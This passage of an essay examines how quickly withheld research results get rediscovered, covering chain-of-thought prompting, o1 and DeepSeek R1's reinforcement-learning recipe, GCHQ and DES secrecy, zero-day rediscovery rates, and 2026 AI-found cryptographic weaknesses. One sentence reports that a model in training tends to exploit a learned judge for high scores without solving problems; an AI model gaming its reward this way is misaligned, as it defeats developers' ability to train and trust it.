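Better models were probably necessary for the method to spread, then, but they were not sufficient. Suppose someone with access to GPT-3 had run Wei's experiments in the autumn of 2020 and was deciding whether to publish. They could have said, correctly, that other people had already found the technique, but publishing would still have given the field its first convincing measurement more than a year early. The gains would have been smaller on the original GPT-3, but DeepMind, at least, would soon have had a larger model to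 try the technique on.

By January 2022 a similar paper would have made less difference. Nye's results were already out, and Gwern's directory lists several other papers from 2021 on getting language models to generate explanations or on splitting a task into a chain of prompts. Without Wei's paper, another group would probably have measured the effect of prompting alone within a year, but there is no way to confirm this.

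In forum debates about whether to publish such findings, some people drew the opposite lesson from Christiano's. They thought keeping the technique within a small circle for so long had slowed AI progress considerably, because laboratories began training their models on written-out steps once the method was well known. Others replied that laboratories had often discussed the idea and took it up as soon as their models were good enough, so they lost almost no time. The Gopher paper is evidence against that reply, but only for one laboratory. How much time the others lost depends on what they were doing privately in 2021, which isn't in the public record.

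Christiano's argument also covered evaluations, which measure what AI systems can do. An evaluation that shows how much a technique improves a model's score is a demonstration, and the field had long lacked one for chain-of-thought prompting. Repeated discovery is therefore weak evidence that publishing an evaluation would change little.

### Agents, which spread before they worked

Christiano made the same claim about language-model agents, which are programs that run a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a line of code, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. He wrote that developers had independently built and explored such tools several times, and named LangChain and AutoGPT as examples.

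The idea is about as old as step-by-step prompting on GPT-3. Gwern describes an early demonstration in which the programmer Sharif Shameem got GPT-3 to control a web browser by dividing the job into smaller ones. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model, WebGPT, to answer questions by browsing the web. In October 2022 Riley Goodside published a prompt that let GPT-3 do accurate arithmetic and look things up in Wikipedia. GPT-3 wrote Python commands, which the user had to paste into another program before pasting the output back (Willison, 2022). A paper on ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, appeared the same month.

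It is harder to tell how many of these were independent. Christiano gave no dates, and by late 2022 anyone building an agent could have read about WebGPT or seen one of the demonstrations. The designs also differ more than forms of step-by-step prompting do. OpenAI had to train WebGPT, for example, while Goodside needed only a prompt.

The stages also came in a different order, with adoption before demonstration. Christiano thought LangChain and AutoGPT had become popular before they worked in practice. One of his critics agreed that AutoGPT did not work, and said he had been looking for a realistic task on which splitting the work among several calls to a model did better than a good prompt. Another participant offered Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft. Its developers had removed parts one at a time and found that performance suffered, and the critic accepted it as a good example.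 By then large numbers of people were already using agents, so a published test could no longer introduce them to the idea, but they could still learn from it which designs were worth building.

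## Reasoning models after OpenAI's o1

A reasoning model writes long chains of thought without being prompted to, because its developer has trained it to find steps that lead to correct answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, on 12 September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high school mathematicians in the United States, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI published the results but not the method. Just over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described how it trained the model.

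DeepSeek's R1 may be weaker evidence than it seems that someone else would soon have found the same thing as OpenAI. DeepSeek knew that o1 existed during the four months between the two releases, and OpenAI later suggested that DeepSeek had also trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

### Learning from answers that a computer can check

The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Give the model a problem with a known answer and have it write several solutions. The solutions differ because the system draws each token at random.
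2. Have a simple program check each final answer, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Adjust the parameters so that the tokens in correct solutions become more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely.
4. Repeat with many more problems.

This is a form of reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error with rewards. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. If the model is right more often when it double-checks a sum, double-checking earns more reward, and the model does it more.

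The algorithm must decide how much credit each solution deserves. An older one, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, avoided this cost by comparing each solution with the others for the same problem. They called their algorithm group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It gives solution *i* an "advantage" of

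Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) ÷ std(r₁, …, r_G)

where rᵢ is the solution's reward, G is the number of solutions and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. A positive advantage makes the solution's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises it for drifting too far from an earlier copy.

Suppose a model tries 17 × 24 four times and gets it right once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433:

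| Final answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 368 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

If three of the four answers were right, each correct one would get an advantage of only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

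The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. For R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 solutions per problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will produce at least one correct solution in 81% of groups of 16, but a model that solves it 1% of the time will do so in only 15%.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied this recipe directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model trained only to predict text. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between set markers. They avoided using a trained model to judge the reasoning, because the model in training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem.

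The AIME score of the resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, according to an expanded version of the paper (the figure in the January version was 71.0%). Its solutions grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. But its solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the team added further stages of training to produce R1.

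### What each group published, and when

| Date | Event | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes GRPO | A cheap algorithm, with modest gains in mathematics |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI announces o1 | Reinforcement learning on chains of thought produces large gains |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek releases a preview, R1-Lite | A second company has a reasoning model |
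| November 2024 | The Allen Institute for AI publishes Tülu 3 | An open recipe for training on checkable answers |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, and Moonshot releases Kimi k1.5 | Two detailed methods for training reasoning models |

DeepSeek had the algorithm seven months before o1, but its February paper describes a rather different project. Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model and raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. They scored solutions with a trained reward model and capped them at 1,024 tokens. The mathematical solutions DeepSeek later collected to train R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens, so most reasoning of that kind would not have fitted within the cap.

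The February results also gave little sign of R1's later success. When Shao's team let the model attempt each problem many times, reinforcement learning made its most common answer right more often but did not increase the share of problems it could solve at least once. The team concluded that training had apparently made the model more consistent without improving its fundamental capabilities. To do better, they proposed searching through a tree of possible solutions and building better models to score each step. Their experiments had also favoured scoring individual steps over whole solutions. R1 succeeded with a simpler approach than the ones they planned to explore.

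*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, included two charts showing that accuracy rose with the amount of computation spent on reinforcement learning and with the time o1 spent thinking about each problem. It also described skills o1 had learned, such as correcting its mistakes and changing approach when stuck, and reproduced several chains of thought from an early version. Apart from these examples, OpenAI hid the raw chains from users and showed them a summary, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

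OpenAI did not disclose o1's algorithm, rewards or training problems. ARC Prize, which runs a competition for AI reasoning, inferred that OpenAI had generated many artificial chains of thought for training, but could not tell how OpenAI selected them. Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* likened o1 to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. That comparison could have misled rivals, because AlphaGo searches ahead through possible moves and R1 does not.

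The Allen Institute, a non-profit research group, came close to the recipe while training a general-purpose model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" as the last stage of training. The institute compared the result with ordinary chat models such as GPT-4o mini. Its paper made an important part of R1's recipe public, along with code and data, but did not show that the technique could produce a model like o1. It also came out two months after o1, so it is weak evidence of what researchers would have done without OpenAI's announcement.

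Moonshot, another Chinese company, reached nearly the same design as DeepSeek. Like DeepSeek, *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) judged each solution against the average reward for its group and used no tree search, second model to predict the reward, or model to score each step. It added a penalty for long solutions. Both companies posted their papers to arXiv on 22 January 2025, so neither could have copied the other's paper.

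But both could have read DeepSeek's February paper and OpenAI's announcement, and Du and colleagues cite OpenAI when they adopt reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The investment site LongPort reports that Moonshot had already released a mathematical model in November and another reasoning model in December. iFlytek, a third Chinese company, launched one on 15 January. Companies that start work after the same news are likely to finish at about the same time, so the cluster of releases in January doesn't show how long any company would have taken without o1.

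### Three ways to match o1

A laboratory that wanted a model like o1 could get one in several ways, and the time it took would mean something different in each case:

| Route | What the laboratory gets from OpenAI | What the delay measures |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the method unaided | Nothing | The rediscovery gap |
| Finding the method after a hint | The knowledge that this approach pays | How long the search takes once people know it is worthwhile |
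| Distillation | Text written by OpenAI's models | How long it takes to collect the text and train on it |

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It can let people reproduce an ability in their own model without knowing how the original developer produced it.

On 28 January 2025 Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, congratulated DeepSeek on X. He wrote that its paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found on the way to o1. Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1, so he was well placed to say that the ideas matched. He also had little to gain from crediting a rival, although his wording made clear that OpenAI had been first. But he could not have known from the paper when DeepSeek's researchers had their ideas or what prompted them. By "independently" he may have meant only that they worked out the method for themselves,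 which they could have done even with a hint from o1.

The next day OpenAI said that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models" (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*). A White House official said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Mercer and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, noted that nobody had yet published confirmation. OpenAI's allegation is consistent with Chen's remark, since a company can work out a method itself and still train on a competitor's text.

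DeepSeek responded to the allegation during the peer review of its paper, which *Nature* published on 17 September 2025. It told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek did not publish the training data needed to check this claim.

Guo and colleagues disclose more about the base model in the expanded paper. They write that some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned from them indirectly. They say they did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of this training. Most large models trained on recent web pages have also been exposed to such answers. But reinforcement learning needs a model that can already solve some problems, so the answers in the base model's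 training data could have helped DeepSeek even if its statement to the referees is true.

R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek did not need to copy o1's reasoning. Its reinforcement learning used problems and answers but no worked solutions, and it scored 77.9% on AIME, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning, which would have made it difficult to collect in bulk.

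R1's training did begin with worked solutions. DeepSeek trained the base model on a few thousand long ones, and the resulting model scored 59.0% on AIME before any reinforcement learning, which shows how powerful distillation can be. According to the expanded paper, these solutions came from R1-Zero, and DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators then made them easier to read. If they had come from o1, DeepSeek would have obtained much of o1's ability without discovering how to produce it.

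Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 hadn't used OpenAI examples. He thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough to work without them. The replications can show that the recipe is sufficient, but not what data DeepSeek used. Distillation is still probably not the main explanation for R1's reasoning, which leaves the question of how much the news that o1 worked helped DeepSeek.

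### What the hint was worth

A hint can save a lot of time without revealing the method. Suppose a laboratory has ten plausible ways to improve its model's reasoning, only one works, and each takes two months to test. If it tries them one at a time in random order, it will find the right one after 11 months on average. If a rival's announcement rules out seven of the ten, the average falls to four months. The announcement can also keep the laboratory from giving up too early, since without it, a laboratory willing to test only five ideas would miss the right one half the time.

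The o1 announcement gave DeepSeek good reasons to persist with reinforcement learning and to raise a 1,024-token cap on solutions. Shao and colleagues had seen this training make a model more consistent but not, apparently, more capable. OpenAI's first chart showed that accuracy kept rising with more of it, and the second showed that longer thinking helped. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero 32,768 tokens per solution, and the model's accuracy jumped when the team later raised the limit to 65,536. It is unclear whether o1 prompted DeepSeek to allow longer solutions or its researchers were already doing so.

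Researchers still had work to do after the hint, because it did not rule out tree search or scoring each reasoning step. The January version of DeepSeek's paper listed both among the team's unsuccessful attempts.

DeepSeek would plausibly have developed a reasoning model soon anyway. Chain-of-thought prompting was well known, PPO dated from 2017, and researchers had trained models on their own correct solutions in 2023. Several of GRPO's developers went on to build R1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a newsletter article on R1, shows that DeepSeek's preview came out only about two months after o1, so the company may have had a similar project under way in September.

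Better base models may also explain the timing. Mercer and colleagues report that researchers had tried similar approaches about two years earlier, with much worse results, and that people suspected the base models were the cause. This fits how GRPO works, since a model that almost never succeeds gets almost nothing to learn from. On this view, several laboratories would have discovered the method once their models were good enough. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that R1 essentially replicated o1, and that several companies could produce such models if they started from a strong base model.

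The effect of better models is hard to separate from the effect of the hint, because outsiders gained a suitable model and the news about o1 in the same month. In September 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model on which researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology later got the recipe to work.

The fact that the ingredients were public is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they are easy to pick out now that DeepSeek has shown which ones matter. In February 2024 its researchers had most of them but still planned to work on tree search and scoring each step. A two-month delay doesn't prove that they had changed course before September either, because reinforcement learning on an existing model can be much quicker than training a new one.

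DeepSeek's expanded paper credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing that rewards for final answers alone lead a model to develop long chains of thought, and Junxiao Song with introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. It gives no dates for this work, but DeepSeek's own records could show whether Wang and Guo got their result before OpenAI's announcement on 12 September 2024. If they did, DeepSeek probably discovered the core of the method without the hint that the announcement gave to later work.

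Even an early date might not rule out a hint, because journalists reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had made progress on mathematical reasoning with a project called Q*. If OpenAI already had the central result behind o1, it kept the details private for about ten months, and no other group is known to have published a comparable model in that time. Another laboratory could have found the method and also kept it private, but those ten months are still better evidence about an unaided search than the four months that followed, when everyone knew that o1 worked.

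After OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave other developers a hint, it took about two months for a preview of R1 to appear and about four for its method to be published. Without the hint, it would probably have taken longer, though the evidence does not show how much longer. R1 therefore does not show that the discovery would have come within four months without OpenAI's announcement.

DeepSeek's paper then gave others the method as well. On 25 January, five days after R1's release, the Hong Kong researchers published an attempt to recreate R1-Zero. According to Mercer and colleagues, the group used only 8,000 problems and raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME score from 16.7% to 33.3%. They used PPO instead of GRPO, which suggests that the algorithm mattered less than the simple rewards. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement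 learning in language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. DeepSeek and Moonshot had large models and experienced teams, so the news about o1 had been enough for them, but a small university group could do much more with a published method.

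## Results that were kept secret: evidence from cryptography and software flaws

DeepSeek published its method for training R1, so nobody can now find out how long the next laboratory would have taken to develop it independently. The same is true of most machine learning results, because the first group usually publishes within months. Laboratories have kept some results secret, as DeepMind did with Gopher, but the known delays in publishing leading language models lasted about a year at most. The companies have also released few records showing who else had reached the same results before publication.

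Cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, has a longer history of secrecy than machine learning. Government agencies and their contractors have sometimes kept a result secret for years before revealing it and when they found it. In the meantime, outsiders who knew nothing about this work found some of the same results and published them. The time between the secret discovery and the outside publication shows how long rediscovery took when the first result was unpublished. Software flaws provide similar evidence, because some people who find them keep them secret in order to use them.

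### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Before public-key cryptography, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which meant meeting or trusting a courier. With public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key secret for decrypting it.

The best-known version, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is much easier than recovering them from the result. Suppose the receiver picks the primes 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55, along with an exponent of 3. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 9. The receiver uses a secret exponent, 7, to calculate 9⁷ = 4,782,969, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper would need the two primes to work out the secret exponent. Anyone can split 55 into 5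 and 11, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer do this in a reasonable time when the product has more than 600 digits.

James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in a secret paper in January 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, but he did not know how to achieve it. *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999) reports that his colleagues spent three years looking for a suitable mathematical function. Then Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, solved the problem in about half an hour. His solution, from November 1973, was essentially RSA. In January 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson described a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

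Outside government, Ralph Merkle began working on the problem in 1974 as a student at Berkeley. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published the general idea in November 1976, together with a key-agreement method very similar to Williamson's. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found RSA. Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, which GCHQ made public only in 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

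The dates of the secret work come from GCHQ, which had an interest in claiming priority. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson questioned its account. But Diffie, who had more to lose than almost anyone, accepted the claim of parallel invention, as Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported. GCHQ also supported its claim with papers written between 1970 and 1987.

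The half hour Cocks took is a poor measure of how hard the problem was, because Ellis had already told GCHQ what to look for. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had similar help from Diffie and Hellman, who had published an explanation of what a public-key system would have to do. They discovered RSA independently of Cocks, but without that explanation the gap between the two discoveries would probably have been longer than three years and five months.

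The academics also found more uses for the idea. Schneier argued in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ's mathematicians were thinking about military communications and did not see that their method solved the problem of distributing keys. They also did not think of digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. An outsider who read GCHQ's papers in 1974 would have learned the mathematics but not some of its most important uses.

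### An attack that IBM knew about in 1974

The second case is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that an IBM team developed around 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977. It uses a secret key to scramble a message in blocks of 64 bits.

Differential cryptanalysis is a way to recover such a key by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. At several points, DES combines the message with part of the key, writing 0 where two bits match and 1 where they don't. For example, the messages 1010 and 0110 differ in their first two bits. Combining each with the key 1100 gives 0110 and 1010, which still differ in those same bits. The attacker can therefore follow the difference through this step without knowing the key.

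DES then passes the bits through lookup tables called S-boxes, which can change the difference. The change depends on the bits themselves, and therefore on the key, but some changes are more common than others. The attacker can work out which keys are most likely by comparing many pairs of encrypted messages.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, in 1990. They found that the Data Encryption Standard (DES) resisted it unusually well, and later learned why. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* reports, in a remark added shortly before the book went to press, that Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, had told them his team knew about the attack in 1974. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, which Coppersmith published in 1994, describes some of the safeguards against it. They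 force an attacker to obtain the encrypted versions of more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen text, about a million gigabytes.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) asked IBM to keep the technique secret, according to the journalist Steven Levy, as cited in an encyclopedia article hosted by the educational library SolarSPELL. Coppersmith explained that the technique worked against many ciphers and that publishing it might have harmed national security.

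Throughout this time, outsiders had a clue in the public S-boxes, which were far more resistant to differential cryptanalysis than random tables would have been. People suspected that the S-boxes contained a hidden weakness, and nobody published the attack that would have explained this resistance until 1990. As with OpenAI's scaling error, public evidence did not lead anyone to the answer quickly.

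Biham and Shamir said that a later cipher, FEAL, motivated the first version of their attack. FEAL's designers lacked the knowledge of the attack that IBM had used to protect DES, and their cipher was much weaker than DES. The secrecy therefore left civilian designers' ciphers exposed to an attack that at least one intelligence agency already understood.

| Result | Secret discovery | Publication or open discovery | Gap |
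|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key agreement over an open line | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

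These figures may overstate the rediscovery gaps. Diffie and Hellman had their ideas before they published them, and another intelligence agency could have made any of these discoveries and stayed silent. Schneier pointed out that nobody outside government knew whether the NSA had developed public-key cryptography for itself. The cases are also famous partly because the secrets lasted so long, so they cannot show how often an important result stays secret for years.

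### How often two people find the same software flaw

For software flaws, researchers can count many cases instead of relying on a few famous ones. A zero-day vulnerability is a security flaw that the software's developer doesn't know about. Someone who finds one can report it for repair, sell it, or keep it to break into computers. Governments that keep such flaws need to know how likely others are to find them.

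In 2017 two studies gave very different answers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, used data from 2002 to 2016 on 207 flaws from a private group that develops ways to exploit them. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. The news site CyberScoop reported that outsiders had found 0.87% of a given stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years.

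Outsiders found fewer flaws over the longer period than the yearly figure would predict. If they had found 5.7% of the remaining flaws every year, they would have found 56% after 14 years. Perhaps they found the easy ones early and left the hard ones, though with so few flaws the difference could also come from the way RAND measured each period.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome browser and the Android phone operating system. They counted a rediscovery when different people reported the same flaw. Their revised rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. Earlier studies had put the rate between 1% and 9%.

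The difference is even larger over short periods. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. At that rate, other people found about 6.5% of Chrome's flaws within a month, more than seven times RAND's 90-day figure.

The studies disagree partly because they counted different things:

| | RAND | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | Flaws that a private group had kept for its own use | Flaws that people had reported to developers |
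| What counted as rediscovery | Someone else found the flaw and made it public | Someone else reported the same flaw |
| When observation ended | Up to 14 years later | Usually soon, because developers repaired the flaw |
| Main result | 5.7% after a year | 12.7% over the period in which a second report was possible |

Ablon's definition of rediscovery leaves out people who found a flaw and kept it secret, as RAND's source did. BASIC, a security think tank, objected that the 5.7% figure looked too low because RAND had not accounted for other groups working on the same software. The flaws RAND studied may also have been unusually hard to find, since a group that wants to use a flaw for years has reason to choose one others are likely to miss.

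The figures from Herr's team are probably biased in the other direction. Developers pay people to report flaws in popular products, which attracts many searchers to the same code. Some of them use the same automated tools, and a new feature can lead them all to search the same code in the same week. Developers also repair the flaws people report, which ends observation when a slower searcher might still have found them. Someone else would have found many of the flaws reported only once if they had stayed open longer.

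An author deciding whether to publish a machine learning result should therefore not apply either figure. But the studies show that the chance of rediscovery depends heavily on how many people are looking in the same place, and that a list of results people chose to hide can give a very different rate from a list they chose to report.

Both sets of data also predate AI systems that can find flaws. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter doesn't measure rediscovery, but there is good reason to expect the rate of rediscovery to rise. If thousands of people ask the same few models to search the same program, many of them will probably find the same flaws.

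Governments have used rediscovery rates to decide which flaws to keep secret. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to use a flaw or tell the software's developer about it. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to share them. A high rate supports telling the developer, since an enemy may soon have the flaw too. But the purpose of telling the developer is to get the flaw repaired, which doesn't justify showing everyone else how to exploit it before the repair is ready.

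### Weaknesses found with unreleased models

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptography that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*). One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and the other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

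The discoveries that followed did affect systems in use, and the companies handled them differently. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries about cryptography "currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break today's public-key systems if engineers can build large enough ones. The next day the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

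On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

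This looks like independent discovery, but the public evidence for it is thin. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness. OpenAI's researchers could also have read Anthropic's July report, which would have given them a reason to test their own models on similar problems.

Outsiders cannot calculate the gap between the two companies' results without the dates. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November, after the NSA asked for a pause. Anthropic may therefore have had its result by October, but the pause could have had another cause. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also asked whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses all along, in which case neither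 company was first.

The companies expected others to make similar discoveries. They pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", and brought forward the replacement of their own vulnerable cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

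Anthropic and OpenAI concluded from this belief that defenders had to hurry and that publishing the methods would give attackers a head start. A researcher defending publication could instead conclude that secrecy is pointless, but the companies' reasoning is sound as long as some time passes before rediscovery and defenders can use it. The British timetable gives organisations until the end of 2030 to replace cryptography in their highest-priority systems. Even at RAND's low rate of 5.7% a year, somebody else would find about one in five such weaknesses in those four years. If two companies did find the same weakness within months of each other, the true rate is much higher. That strengthens the case for replacing the cryptography quickly, but it does not make publication safer in the meantime.

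Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, similarly supported caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to respond, but opposed slowing the research itself. She has a commercial interest as a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies have an interest in continuing their tests. The argument still holds if adversaries are close behind, because halting research would then leave defenders ignorant without protecting them for long. Nobody has published an estimate of how close adversaries are.

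The US government may restrict the research anyway. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported that the NSA was considering sweeping limits on AI companies. According to Faisal, the proposals include requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive work and letting the agency see any significant findings first.

Withholding the methods also did not keep outsiders from learning where to look, because a warning has to tell people what to replace, which suggests what is broken. Soghoian recounts that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out. Valsorda inferred that the discovery might be a way to break common 256-bit elliptic curves, a type of public-key cryptography, without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source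 had told him much the same about one such curve. Neither account is confirmed, but if they are right, rival researchers got a valuable hint from the warning within days. Soghoian himself complains that the authorities disclosed too little, because frightened organisations may rush the replacement and break important systems.

### What can be done during the wait

A software developer who learns of a flaw can repair it, and once users install the repair, the flaw is of little use to attackers. Replacing weak cryptography takes longer and cannot protect messages that attackers have already recorded, but it also eventually removes most of the danger. In both fields, someone who finds a weakness can aim to keep it secret until the repair or replacement is in place.

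Delaying publication can give a developer time to fix a software flaw, but a training method keeps working however long it is withheld. DeepSeek's recipe would have been just as useful to a company building a stronger model if it had been published five years later. A delay still gives people time to test models and prepare safeguards. An author can also share an analysis privately with people who work on safety, but those people can't remove the problem as a software developer can after a private warning.

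Rediscovery probably takes less time for a popular problem in machine learning than it did in cryptography. Few people outside government studied codes in the early 1970s, whereas several groups found flow matching within a month because so many researchers were trying to improve image generators. The cryptography cases are a better guide to neglected questions, and to results that only a few organisations can afford to find, as with GPT-3.

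Commercial secrets are also harder to keep than an intelligence agency's. An agency that can read its enemies' messages benefits most if they never suspect it. An AI company makes money by selling products that use its discoveries, so OpenAI could not have sold o1 without giving its rivals a hint.

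## Estimating the wait from an incomplete record

Nobody can measure how long an unaided search would have taken because of the hint from o1, and most other cases are similarly incomplete. The table gives the earliest date the evidence supports for each discovery. For most of the machine learning results, this is a publication date rather than the discovery date.

| Result | First known discovery | Next independent discovery | Hint in between | Evidence about the gap |
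|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, general form | Linnainmaa, 1970 | Werbos, 1974 | None known | Fair: two dated theses |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | None from GCHQ | Good, though GCHQ supplied the first date |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | Oddly strong public S-boxes | Good: a designer's later account |
| Variational autoencoder | Amsterdam, December 2013 | DeepMind, January 2014 | None known | Good on independence, fair on the gap |
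| Gumbel-softmax | DeepMind and Oxford, 2 November 2016 | Google Brain, 3 November 2016 | None | Very good on independence, poor on the gap, because of a shared deadline |
| A model like GPT-3 | OpenAI, perhaps October 2019 | None known; Gopher followed in December 2020 | OpenAI's papers | No independent discovery to measure |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | GPT-3 users, July 2020 | Other users, days or weeks later | Possible, through forums | Fair |
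| Compute-optimal scaling | DeepMind, by March 2022 | None established; OpenAI may have been first | Unknown | Poor |
| Flow matching | Texas, 7 September 2022 | New York, 30 September 2022 | None known | Good on independence, fair on the gap |
| Speculative decoding | Google Research, 30 November 2022 | DeepMind, 2 February 2023 | None known | Good on independence, fair on the gap |
| Squeezing rotary positions | kaiokendev, by 23 June 2023 | Meta, by 27 June 2023 | None until Meta had finished | Good on independence, fair on the gap |
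| Cause of OpenAI's scaling error | Pearce and Song, June 2024 | Porian and colleagues, June 2024 | None known | Good on independence, fair on the gap |
| Training method behind o1 | OpenAI, by September 2024 | None established; DeepSeek followed by January 2025 | The o1 announcement | Poor: no date for DeepSeek's main idea |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography | Anthropic or OpenAI, 2026 | The other company, 2026 | Possibly Anthropic's July report | Poor: no dates, and perhaps different weaknesses |

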